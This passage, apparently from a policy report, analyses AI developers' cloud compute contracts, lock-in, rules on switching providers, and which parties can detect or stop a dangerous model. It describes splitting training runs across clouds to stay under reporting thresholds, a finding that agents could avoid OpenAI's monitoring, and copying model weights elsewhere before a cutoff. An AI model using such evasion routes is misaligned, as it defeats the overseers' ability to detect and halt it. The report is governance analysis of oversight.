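| R | The new supplier charges 15 percent more for four years | $6bn |
| F | Shares in Birch that Alder would have received for completing the contract | $1bn |
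| Total | | $48.8bn |

The payments still owed make up 82 percent of the total, so the first thing to look for in a real contract is what the developer owes if it leaves early. Alder would keep using Birch's chips until the contract ended and look elsewhere only for extra capacity.

### How far the supplier could raise its price

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the economics of switching costs, including several models by Klemperer. In the simplest one, two identical suppliers compete to sell to one customer in each of two periods. Changing suppliers costs the customer s, and neither supplier can commit in advance to its second-period price. In the second period, the rival would offer to sell at cost, so the existing supplier can charge almost s above cost and keep the customer.

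Birch can't use this power while the contract fixes the price per chip. But a cloud contract may fix only the customer's minimum spending and let the supplier change its prices. Under such a contract, Alder would still owe $40 billion if it left, and Birch could more than double the price of the same computing before leaving became cheaper. At renewal, Alder owes nothing more and has earned its shares in Birch, so only S, D, T and R remain.

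| When Birch raises its price | Another supplier's price per year | Alder's cost of leaving | Most that Alder would pay Birch per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, if the contract fixes only minimum spending | $11.5bn | $48.8bn | $22.2bn |
| At a four-year renewal, during a shortage | $11.5bn | $7.8bn | $11.95bn |
| At a four-year renewal, with plenty of chips | $10bn | $1.8bn | $10.45bn |

During a shortage, most of Birch's bargaining power at renewal comes from the shortage itself. Birch could charge 15 percent more even if switching were free.

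Suppliers that expect to profit later will compete harder for the first contract. If supplying Alder costs $40 billion per four-year contract and switching suppliers would cost Alder $1.8 billion, the model predicts a price of $38.2 billion for the first contract and $41.8 billion for the second. The total is $80 billion, the same as without switching costs. The large discounts that FTC staff found in the cloud partnerships might partly compensate developers in advance for higher prices later.

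Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. A supplier may spend its expected profit on marketing instead of discounts, and charging a high price later makes the customer buy too little.

A supplier can also exploit a locked-in customer by providing worse service at the same price. For compute, this could mean late delivery, which a fixed price would not protect Alder against. According to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*, Microsoft said in January 2026 that it allocates scarce chips first to its own products, then to its research teams, and only then to its cloud customers.

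The existing supplier has less power when there are many contract periods, because a rival will offer a discount to win the customer's later business too. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance, after allowing for interest, that a customer will need another contract. Farrell and Klemperer's formulas then give a price of $38.6 billion for a new customer and $40.4 billion for a locked-in one, so Birch could charge Alder about $10.1 billion a year at renewal instead of $10.45 billion. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits.

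### Moving a model to different chips

Any of the main AI chips can work with a model's weights, but the software is harder to move. Nvidia's chips run programs built with its CUDA tools, Google's rely on a compiler called XLA, and Amazon's have a toolkit called Neuron. Frameworks such as PyTorch hide many of the differences, so engineers may quickly get a model working on a new chip, but it will run slowly. To make it fast, they have to rewrite the small programs that do most of the arithmetic. They also have to split the model across chips differently, because the chips differ in memory and network connections.

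The model may also behave differently on the new chips. Anthropic, which runs Claude on all three companies' chips, reported in September 2025 that a compiler fault on Google's chips had sometimes made Claude miss the most likely next word. A developer that moves a model therefore has to test its answers as well as its speed.

Developers rarely publish how much time or money such a move takes. OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud began in 2019 and was apparently still unfinished after 17 months. This gives only some idea of the time needed now, because the move probably didn't require a different chipmaker and AI may since have reduced the work. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching "at least to a degree" (*Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026).

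Uncertainty about the cost of rewriting the software matters mainly at renewal. If the rewrite cost Alder $1.8 billion instead of $0.6 billion, leaving now would cost $50 billion, only 2 percent more. But if chips were plentiful at renewal, Birch could charge up to $10.75 billion a year instead of $10.45 billion.

### How often cloud customers switch

Fewer than 1 percent of customers change cloud provider in a year, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Large customers are more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but they still spend most of their money with one. The CMA blames transfer fees, incompatible services and staff who know only one company's system. Low switching alone does not prove lock-in, but the CMA also found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years.

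These findings mostly concern ordinary businesses. The CMA noted that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented AI chips directly. Transfer fees matter most to small customers and to those that store a lot of data relative to their spending. Alder's $10 million transfer bill is 0.1 percent of what it pays Birch in a year, and copying a two-terabyte file of weights would cost it $100. Time could be a bigger problem, because moving all 200 petabytes over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 46 days.

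The CMA also examined agreements that commit customers to spending a certain amount. It decided these did not harm competition in their current form, because other cloud companies could profitably compete against them. That may well be right for a typical business, but a developer's commitments can be much larger and harder to escape. For Alder, committed spending matters far more than the transfer fees that worried the CMA.

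### Where the UK and EU rules stand

The CMA's investigators recommended in July 2025 that its board prioritize investigating whether to give Amazon and Microsoft *strategic market status* in cloud services. This status would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board accepted voluntary changes instead. Both companies agreed to give UK customers who are switching at least 180 days without transfer fees, even if they move only one service. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, reports that the decision started a debate about whether the CMA was doing enough.

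On 16 October 2026 the CMA announced that AWS and Microsoft had made progress but needed to do more. They had connected their data centers directly to competitors', starting with Google's. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and may still open a full cloud investigation. It has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by February 2027.

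The EU's Data Act sets binding rules on switching cloud providers. Providers may currently charge a departing customer only the direct costs of the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all, according to *Switching charge* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. A customer that uses two clouds at once may still have to pay the actual cost of moving data between them (Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). Contracts must let a customer start switching with no more than two months' notice, and the move should normally take at most 30 days (Mondaq's *The EU Data Act’s Switching Framework*).

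But the Act does not stop companies from agreeing fixed-term contracts with "proportionate early termination penalties" (quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman). It does not make clear which penalties are allowed (DLA Piper, 2025). Proposed amendments would confirm that cloud companies may charge such penalties (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*). EU governments agreed their position on the wider package that includes these amendments in October 2026, and negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

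If the Data Act covered Alder's contract, its ban on switching charges would save Alder $10 million. A rule capping penalties at half the remaining payments would save it $20 billion, 2,000 times as much. But the Act protects customers in the EU, so it may not apply to a contract between two American companies.

### Lock-in through sales

A cloud company can also be a developer's main route to its customers. Reuters found that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's platforms. A business that already uses one of these clouds can add Claude to its existing bill and rely on security checks it has already done. If that cloud stopped offering Claude, the business might switch to another model there instead of signing a new contract with Anthropic.

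The cost of leaving should therefore include profit from customers who would not follow the developer. Suppose Alder sells $8 billion a year through Birch's platform and would lose a quarter of those sales if it left. At a profit of 50 cents per dollar of sales, Alder would lose $1 billion in profit a year, or $4 billion over four years. That is more than twice the combined cost of the software work and the delay, and it would let Birch charge another $1 billion a year at renewal.

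This cost arises only if Alder loses the sales channel as well as the computing. Alder might rent its training chips elsewhere and still sell through Birch, so a reader has to check whether Alder's contract ties the sales channel to the computing.

The 47 percent figure probably overstates Anthropic's dependence on either Amazon or Google. It combines two competing platforms, and some customers would buy directly from Anthropic if they had to. Amazon and Google also want to offer a model that their customers ask for. But Anthropic was the more dependent side in 2025. The two platforms brought in nearly half of its revenue, while the CMA found that selling access to AI models was still a relatively small part of the three largest cloud companies' businesses.

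### Whether several suppliers solve the problem

If Alder's model already runs well on a second supplier's chips, Alder can switch to that supplier with almost no software work or delay. When chips are plentiful, Birch could charge Alder hardly more at renewal than any other supplier would. A second supplier also helps if Birch delivers late.

These benefits depend on what Alder has promised each supplier. Suppose it expects to need $15 billion of computing next year and has promised to spend $10 billion with Birch. It can spend the other $5 billion with whichever supplier makes the best offer. If it then signs a long contract for $4 billion a year with Maple, another cloud company, only $1 billion remains open, about 7 percent of what it needs. If it turns out to need only $12 billion, it will pay for $2 billion of computing it doesn't use, which wouldn't have happened with the Birch contract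 alone.

Maple therefore makes Alder less dependent on Birch but also less able to change its plans. Anthropic is in a similar position on a larger scale, with minimum payments of $276.2 billion to three cloud companies. The share of next year's computing that a developer has not yet promised to buy from anyone is a better measure of its freedom than the number of suppliers it has.

Two cloud companies may also depend on the same chipmaker. If both rent out Nvidia's chips, Alder can play them off against each other on price, but a shortage at Nvidia would affect both.

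### Suppliers that depend on a developer

The supplier may be locked in too. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to Infobae. At the end of that quarter OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills, which are not additional revenue. Microsoft did not disclose how the $10 billion was split between cloud services and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

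OpenAI makes up a much larger share of Microsoft's future business. In January 2026 it accounted for 45 percent, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion *backlog*, the revenue still to come from signed contracts with business customers. That $281 billion equals seven years of revenue at the latest quarterly rate. The backlog grew to $677 billion by the end of September, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), but OpenAI's share may have changed since January.

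Oracle depends on OpenAI even more. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in its 2025 financial year. Oracle's backlog was $523 billion at the end of November 2025, so the OpenAI contract could have made up as much as 57 percent of it.

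A supplier in this position has good reason to renegotiate if the developer cannot pay. Microsoft made a net profit of $36.6 billion in the September quarter, so it could absorb a large loss more easily than Oracle.

The balance of power also changes with the market, because a shortage strengthens Birch and a glut strengthens Alder. Large figures on both sides therefore don't mean the two companies are equally dependent at any given moment.

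### Terms that reduce lock-in

Changing one term at a time in Alder's contract shows which terms matter most:

| Change | Cost of leaving now |
|---|---|
| None | $48.8bn |
| Alder's software already runs on the new chips, which cuts S to $0.1bn and D to $0.3bn | $47.4bn |
| The contract has one year left instead of four | $14.3bn |
| Alder can leave on 90 days' notice | $11.3bn |
| Alder can rent the chips to others at the price it pays | $8.8bn |

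Portable software hardly helps while Alder owes $40 billion. It helps much more at renewal, when it would cut the premium Birch could charge over a competitor's price from 4.5 percent to about 1 percent. Short contracts and portable software therefore work best together.

A resale right, which lets a customer rent out unused capacity, is most valuable in a shortage. In a glut, Alder might get back only 60 percent of what it pays and would still lose $16 billion over the rest of the contract. Birch may also refuse to let Alder sublet to certain customers, such as Birch's competitors, so the contract should specify who is acceptable.

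Financing can lock a developer in even if its cloud contract is short. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio, for example, generally ties the site to Nvidia's designs for at least 20 years. By contrast, a lender that accepts any suitable chip as collateral leaves the developer free to choose a different chipmaker for the next generation. Shares that a developer earns by buying more from one supplier have a milder effect than Nvidia's guarantee, because the developer can still leave if it is willing to give up the shares.

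### The case for long commitments

Much of the capacity might not exist without long contracts. A cloud company has to pay for chips, buildings and power connections before it earns anything from them. According to DLA Piper, officials and legal writers think a provider can sometimes recover its initial costs only if the customer commits to a fixed term or a fixed amount of computing. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that customers had already contracted for most of its AI chips for the chips' entire useful life.

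If Birch paid $50,000 per chip, as in the earlier example, the 570,000 chips Alder uses cost about $28.5 billion. Birch keeps about $8.3 billion a year from Alder's payments after running costs, so it needs nearly three and a half years to recover the purchase price, even without interest. If Alder could leave after one year, Birch would risk having to recover the remaining $20.2 billion from customers it had not yet found. It would therefore either charge more per hour or buy fewer chips, and its lenders would probably lend less.

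This supports a contract of four or five years for chips. A ten-year commitment needs another justification, such as a building or a power plant that takes longer to pay for. It also doesn't follow that Alder should owe the full $40 billion if it leaves now, because Birch has only about half that amount left to recover on the chips.

Alder could instead propose an exit fee equal to the part of the purchase price that Birch had not yet recovered, minus whatever Birch earned from new customers. The fee would be at most $20.2 billion now and $3.6 billion in two years. Birch would give up some of the profit it expected from the later years, so it would probably want more than $2 per chip per hour. Any lender relying on Alder's payments would also have to agree.

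## Judging who can detect a dangerous system and who can stop it

The parties that can stop a dangerous model are often not the ones that know it is dangerous. A cloud company, for example, can cut off a developer's chips within minutes, but it may not know that the model running on them is dangerous. It therefore helps to assess separately what each party to a deal could notice and what it could stop.

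### What a cloud company can observe

Cloud companies keep detailed records to bill customers and repair machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined which of these records could help a government oversee AI, and interviewed six cloud companies about what they already collect.

| What the cloud company can record | What it suggests | Can the customer disguise it? |
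|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often, with false details |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Electricity use and traffic between servers | Whether the customer is training a model or running one | Partly, but the work slows down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, more precisely | Partly, but the work slows down |
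| Code, training data and conversations | What the model is and what people do with it | Usually no need, because the cloud company does not look |

A supplier can roughly estimate how much computing a customer has done from the number of chips and hours. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, rents 20,000 chips from Birch, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and gets 40 percent of that in practice. In 90 days, Alder can do about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, so Birch could tell from its bills that Alder's run was below the reporting threshold.

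But Alder could train for 90 days at Birch, copy its latest checkpoint to Maple, another cloud company, and train there for 90 more. The whole run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, and neither company would see more than half of it. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies also monitor a customer's computing speed and share information about large customers with each other. Sharing this information could raise problems under privacy and competition law.

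Heim and colleagues expected this kind of evasion to be difficult, because a training run ten times the threshold would have to be spread across more than ten companies. Their argument weakens as training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model may then need less compute than the threshold.

A cloud company can also try to work out what kind of job a customer is running. In one study that Heim and colleagues describe, a program trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Real customers' jobs vary more than these test jobs did. Even with a 5 percent error rate, if Birch checked 1,000 large jobs a year and ten of them were unreported training runs, it would get about 60 warnings, of which about 50 would be false.

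None of these records shows what a model can do. A model that helps design vaccines and one that helps design viruses may use the same chips and power and produce similar network traffic. To tell them apart, Birch would have to read Alder's data or test the model, which contracts and encryption normally prevent. A cloud company that sells the model through its own service can see much more, as AWS can when it reviews conversations with Claude Fable.

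Confidential computing might one day let Alder prove to Birch that it had run a particular safety test, without showing Birch the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully tested this in commercial use.

### What lenders, evaluators and governments see

Lenders see even less than cloud companies, because the reports they receive cover money and equipment.

*Embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, see far more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organizations, including METR. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information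 and ask them to delay publication.

An earlier test at OpenAI shows that this access can reveal problems that would be missed by a cloud company, which would see only that its chips were in use. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models.

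Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict or close the bank, while METR can only warn Anthropic and publish what it finds. Anthropic also decides whom to let in. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic is willing to embed evaluators on its own initiative but would slow its development only together with the rest of the industry.

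Governments can demand documents, test some models before release and draw on secret intelligence, so they may know things that no supplier or evaluator does, such as which foreign group is trying to use a model. But they depend heavily on the developer for routine information about a model's behavior.

### Rules on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of whoever ultimately owns it, and to report foreign customers that trained very large models. Heim and colleagues note that critics objected that the identity checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive.

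The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, the 2023 order on AI, in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks are based on the other order, from January 2021, which concerns foreign hackers who rent American servers. By the middle of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule. Anyone relying on such checks would need to find out whether it has done so since.

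Other laws already give cloud companies some reason to know their customers. The companies are barred from serving people or companies under US sanctions. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned them that they may need a license if they know a Chinese company will use their chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A duty that depends on knowledge can discourage a company from asking questions, although the department listed warning signs to look into.

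Identity checks are useful against a customer that hides behind a front company. They would add almost nothing with Alder, because Birch already knows who it is. The proposed rule also left out American customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to American developers that use very large amounts of computing, partly to confirm what they report about themselves.

### Five ways to stop a system

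| Means | Who can use it | Speed | Precision | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | The cloud company | Minutes | Low: it usually stops the customer's other work too | The same model on other companies' chips |
| Ending a contract | Either side, if the contract allows it | Often months | Low | Everything until the end date, then the model on other chips |
| Foreclosing on a loan | A lender, but only after a default | Weeks or months | None: the model's behavior is irrelevant | Probably everything, since a buyer will want the customers |
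| Withdrawing the model | The developer | About an hour on its own service | High: it can stop a single version | Copies held by licensees, thieves or the public |
| Government order | An authority with the legal power | Hours, once officials have decided | Depends on the wording | Whatever the order leaves out, and copies abroad |

Heim and colleagues thought a cloud company could easily shut out a customer, but could not yet shut out one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Birch could take a milder step, such as reducing the number of chips Alder may use, but Alder would then choose which programs to stop. A cloud company that sells the model through its own service can act against that model alone by removing it from sale.

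The developer has the most precise means of stopping a dangerous system and usually the best information about it, but it loses revenue when it withdraws a model. If it refuses to act, the system may keep running unless someone else can stop it. In three recent cases, a party other than the developer or customer cut off a service or claimed the right to do so.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

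In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the collection was in a data center in the Netherlands.

In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft announced that it had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

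The Guardian's report led to a second review. Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers barred it from reading the unit's files, so it relied on its own business records. These supported parts of the report by showing how much storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry. He thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its reporters had used sources Microsoft could not.

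Microsoft already had the records that confirmed the story. They were the kind Heim and colleagues expected a cloud company to have, but they meant little until journalists explained what the storage was for.

Microsoft's action was fairly precise, since it left other services to Israel in place, including cybersecurity. But it came seven weeks after the report, and the unit had apparently moved its data within days of the report. The Guardian reported that the unit held up to 8,000 terabytes and planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. A connection of 400 gigabits per second could copy that much in less than two days, and the weights of a model with a trillion parameters in 40 seconds. A developer that expects to be cut off therefore has plenty of time to copy its model elsewhere.

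The case concerned surveillance by a customer, not a dangerous AI model, but it shows that a large supplier will sometimes give up part of an important customer's business, at least under public pressure.

### SpaceX and its rival's computing

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, then wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Three months before the agreement, Musk had called Anthropic "evil".

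Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the press release did not include this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, objected that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

The published terms do not settle the matter. They describe only an exit on notice, and the date from which either side may use it has changed several times:

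| Date in 2026 | Where the terms appeared | When either side could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | On 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk's posts | After 180 days, on 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | After three months, on 90 days' notice |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | After fixed periods ending in January and March 2027, on 90 days' notice |

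The first version comes from an extract that Willison (2026) published, and the second from a Reuters report that The Telegraph India ran as *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the later filings. Musk's account fits SpaceX's final prospectus only if the 180 days included the notice period.

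None of these versions mentions harm to humanity, but a short prospectus summary could omit such a clause, and cloud contracts usually include some right to suspend a customer. SpaceX did not file the contracts. When the SEC's staff asked why, the company replied that its business did not depend on them because other customers would want the same chips and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk's right to reclaim the computing capacity on grounds of harm is therefore unconfirmed.

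The later amendments made Anthropic's supply more secure. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice in August and had its chips back by early November. Under the October terms, the earliest exits are in early April 2027 for one agreement and at the end of May for the other. Taking the chips back this winter would break the contract unless SpaceX has a separate right based on harm, which would now be its only quick way to end the agreements.

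From April, SpaceX will hardly need such a right unless it is in a hurry, because it can give 90 days' notice for purely commercial reasons. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing became scarce. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* pointed out that the short term would let SpaceX return the chips to Grok. The notice period would be far too long to stop a model that was helping someone attack a hospital, but it would give Anthropic time to look for other chips.

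SpaceX also has a lot to lose. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Anthropic's bill should grow to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). SpaceX could probably find other customers during a shortage, but replacing that much revenue would take time.

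### The US order against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, which tells a single company that it needs a license to export a particular product. The letter covered Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner anywhere access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The law firm called the step unprecedented because it applied export controls to AI models and to the service of providing access to them.

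Anthropic switched off both models for all customers late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order did not require it to cut off Americans, but to keep serving them Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality, which may explain why it shut out everyone.

The government eased the order two weeks later by letting some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). It withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Anthropic planned to restore access the next day (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business'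 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The order took effect within hours and stopped two named models wherever they were running, while Anthropic's older models and its chips stayed in use. A supplier could not easily have done the same. If a cloud company had suspended Anthropic's account, it would also have stopped the older models on its own machines, and Fable would have kept running on other cloud companies' machines.

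The order also had serious weaknesses as a safety measure:

- It concerned who had access, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably continue to run the models. An export rule is a poor fit if the danger comes from an American user or from the model itself.
- It could have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models while the company was trying to make them safer.
- The government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* analyzed it, so outsiders could not judge whether the evidence justified it.
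- It worked because Anthropic obeyed. Officials did not take over a data center or the weights, and a developer willing to break the law could have kept a hidden copy running.

### Whether suppliers should judge

Heim and colleagues argue for using suppliers as an outside check on developers. They compare cloud companies to banks, which have to verify their customers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse a payment. Only a few cloud companies can supply enough chips for the most advanced models, so a government would have few companies to supervise. A supplier can also act when a developer's managers ignore warnings. Microsoft's 2025 decision to restrict a customer it had a commercial reason to keep partly supports this view.

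The opposing view is that suppliers have too many other interests. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic, it would weaken a competitor but lose a large customer. If Amazon did so, it would also damage its own investment. These interests could lead a supplier to act too readily or not at all, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A bank, by contrast, seldom competes with the customers whose payments it checks.

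Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company and a developer with close financial ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. Such ties are now normal for the largest developers. Heim and colleagues propose more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on such partnerships.

The case for relying on suppliers is strong for keeping records and carrying out someone else's order. It is much weaker for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to run, because suppliers lack the information and independence to judge. The case is stronger in an emergency that the supplier can see for itself. If Alder's model began attacking Birch's own network, Birch would have good evidence and no time to wait for a committee.

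Alder's contract with Birch could reflect this distinction. If Birch had evidence of an attack under way, it could suspend the responsible program for up to 72 hours, but would have to give the evidence to Alder and an independent evaluator at once. For any other concern, Birch would report to the evaluator and keep the service running until the evaluator or a government authority decided. It would also preserve its records and let Alder copy its weights to secure storage unless an authority forbade this. Alder would pay the evaluator in advance so that it could not stop the review by withholding the fee.

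Under this arrangement, a slow or timid evaluator might let a dangerous model run for weeks, and Birch could do nothing even though it was right to be worried. The contract should therefore set a deadline for the evaluator's decision, such as seven days, after which Birch may suspend the model until the evaluator answers.

### When one of five suppliers withdraws

Suppose Alder now rents 100,000 chips from five cloud companies, which provide 30,000, 25,000, 20,000, 15,000 and 10,000. It uses 30,000 chips to serve customers and the rest for training and research. This split is close to Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, when serving customers took at most 27 percent of its spending on compute, according to Tom's Hardware. Like Anthropic, Alder treats its computing as a single pool for all its work.

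Birch, the largest of the five, concludes that Alder's newest model is dangerous and cuts Alder off. Alder disagrees and takes chips away from research so it can keep its customers.

| Suppliers that withdraw | Chips left | Share of customer service that Alder can keep | Chips left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100% | 70,000 |
| The largest | 70,000 | 100% | 40,000 |
| The two largest | 45,000 | 100% | 15,000 |
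| The three largest | 25,000 | 83% | None |
| The four largest | 10,000 | 33% | None |
| All five | None | None | None |

When Birch withdraws, Alder loses 30 percent of its chips, but no customer loses access to the model. The withdrawal may even make matters worse, because Alder might cut the research needed to repair the model. Even after four suppliers have left, the remaining 10,000 chips could run 312 copies of a model that needs 32 chips per copy.

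The table assumes that any chip can do any of Alder's work. But some software may run on only one supplier's chips, and moving thousands of customers at short notice could cause failures. Birch's withdrawal would then do more damage, but the damage would affect whatever was running at Birch, which might not include the dangerous model.

Spreading its work across five suppliers makes Alder less vulnerable to any one of them cutting it off, whether the cutoff is mistaken, self-interested or justified. Suppose each supplier decides independently, with a 60 percent chance of cutting Alder off if Alder's model is dangerous and a 5 percent chance of wrongly doing so in a year when it is not.

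| | One supplier | Five suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one acts against a dangerous model | 60% | 99% |
| All act, so the dangerous model stops | 60% | 8% |
| At least one wrongly cuts Alder off in a safe year | 5% | 23% |
| All wrongly cut Alder off in a safe year | 5% | Almost never |

Real suppliers would influence one another. If Birch published convincing evidence, the other four might follow, and the chance of a complete stop would be well above 8 percent. But they might also see an opportunity to win Birch's share of Alder's business.

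With five suppliers, at least one will almost certainly raise the alarm about a dangerous model, but the suppliers are unlikely to stop it by themselves. More suppliers also mean more false alarms. Both are reasons to send a supplier's warning to someone who can examine the model and then get an order that binds Alder and all five suppliers at once. Without such an authority, the only quick way to stop the model everywhere Alder runs it is for Alder to withdraw it.

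## Estimating what a safety pause costs under fixed payments

A developer that withdraws a dangerous model loses revenue, and under a take-or-pay contract it also keeps paying for any chips left idle. These losses may make it less willing to correct its own systems, depending on what it has to stop, how else it can use the chips, and how close it is to running out of money.

### One formula for three decisions

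"Pausing" can mean three things. If a developer stops a training run, many chips go idle at once, and revenue from the next model is delayed. If it delays the release of a finished model, few chips are idle because training is over, but it loses the extra sales the model would have brought. If it withdraws a model already in use, it loses existing sales, and some customers may never come back.

The same formula works for all three:

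**Monthly cost of a pause = P + L − U**

- **P:** payments for the chips that the pause leaves idle
- **L:** lost profit, after the cost of compute
- **U:** what the developer gets from the idle chips by renting them out, running existing models on them or using them for safety research

If the developer paid only for chips it used, P and U would both be zero. So P − U is the part of the cost that comes from the fixed contract. The rest, L, would be the same however the developer paid for its chips.

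### The formula with Anthropic's figures

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. That is about $5.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending a month. If serving customers still took at most 27 percent of compute spending, as in the first half of the year, it cost Anthropic no more than 16 cents per dollar of revenue.

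The example needs five assumptions. The first uses a figure from Anthropic's prospectus, the compute cost in the fourth is roughly the 16 cents just calculated, and the rest are invented.

1. The training run would have used all the capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, which should cost about $3.1 billion a month from December. A real run might need much less.
2. The new model would add $1 billion a month to revenue.
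3. The withdrawn model brings in $3 billion a month, and customers worth $1 billion of that accept an older model instead.
4. Each dollar of lost revenue would have paid for 15 cents of compute and 15 cents of other costs that end with the sale, and left 70 cents of profit.
5. Anthropic recovers 80 percent of what idle chips cost in a shortage, and 20 percent in a glut.

| Decision | P | L | U in a shortage | Monthly cost in a shortage | Monthly cost in a glut |
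|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the training run | $3.10bn | $0.70bn | $2.48bn | $1.32bn | $3.18bn |
| Delay the release | $0.15bn | $0.70bn | $0.12bn | $0.73bn | $0.82bn |
| Withdraw the model | $0.30bn | $1.40bn | $0.24bn | $1.46bn | $1.64bn |

The cost of delaying or withdrawing a model is almost all lost profit, so fixed payments hardly affect it. They matter much more when a developer pauses a training run, making up $0.62 billion of the $1.32 billion cost in a chip shortage and $2.48 billion of the $3.18 billion cost in a glut. A take-or-pay contract therefore mainly discourages a developer from pausing training when nobody else wants the chips.

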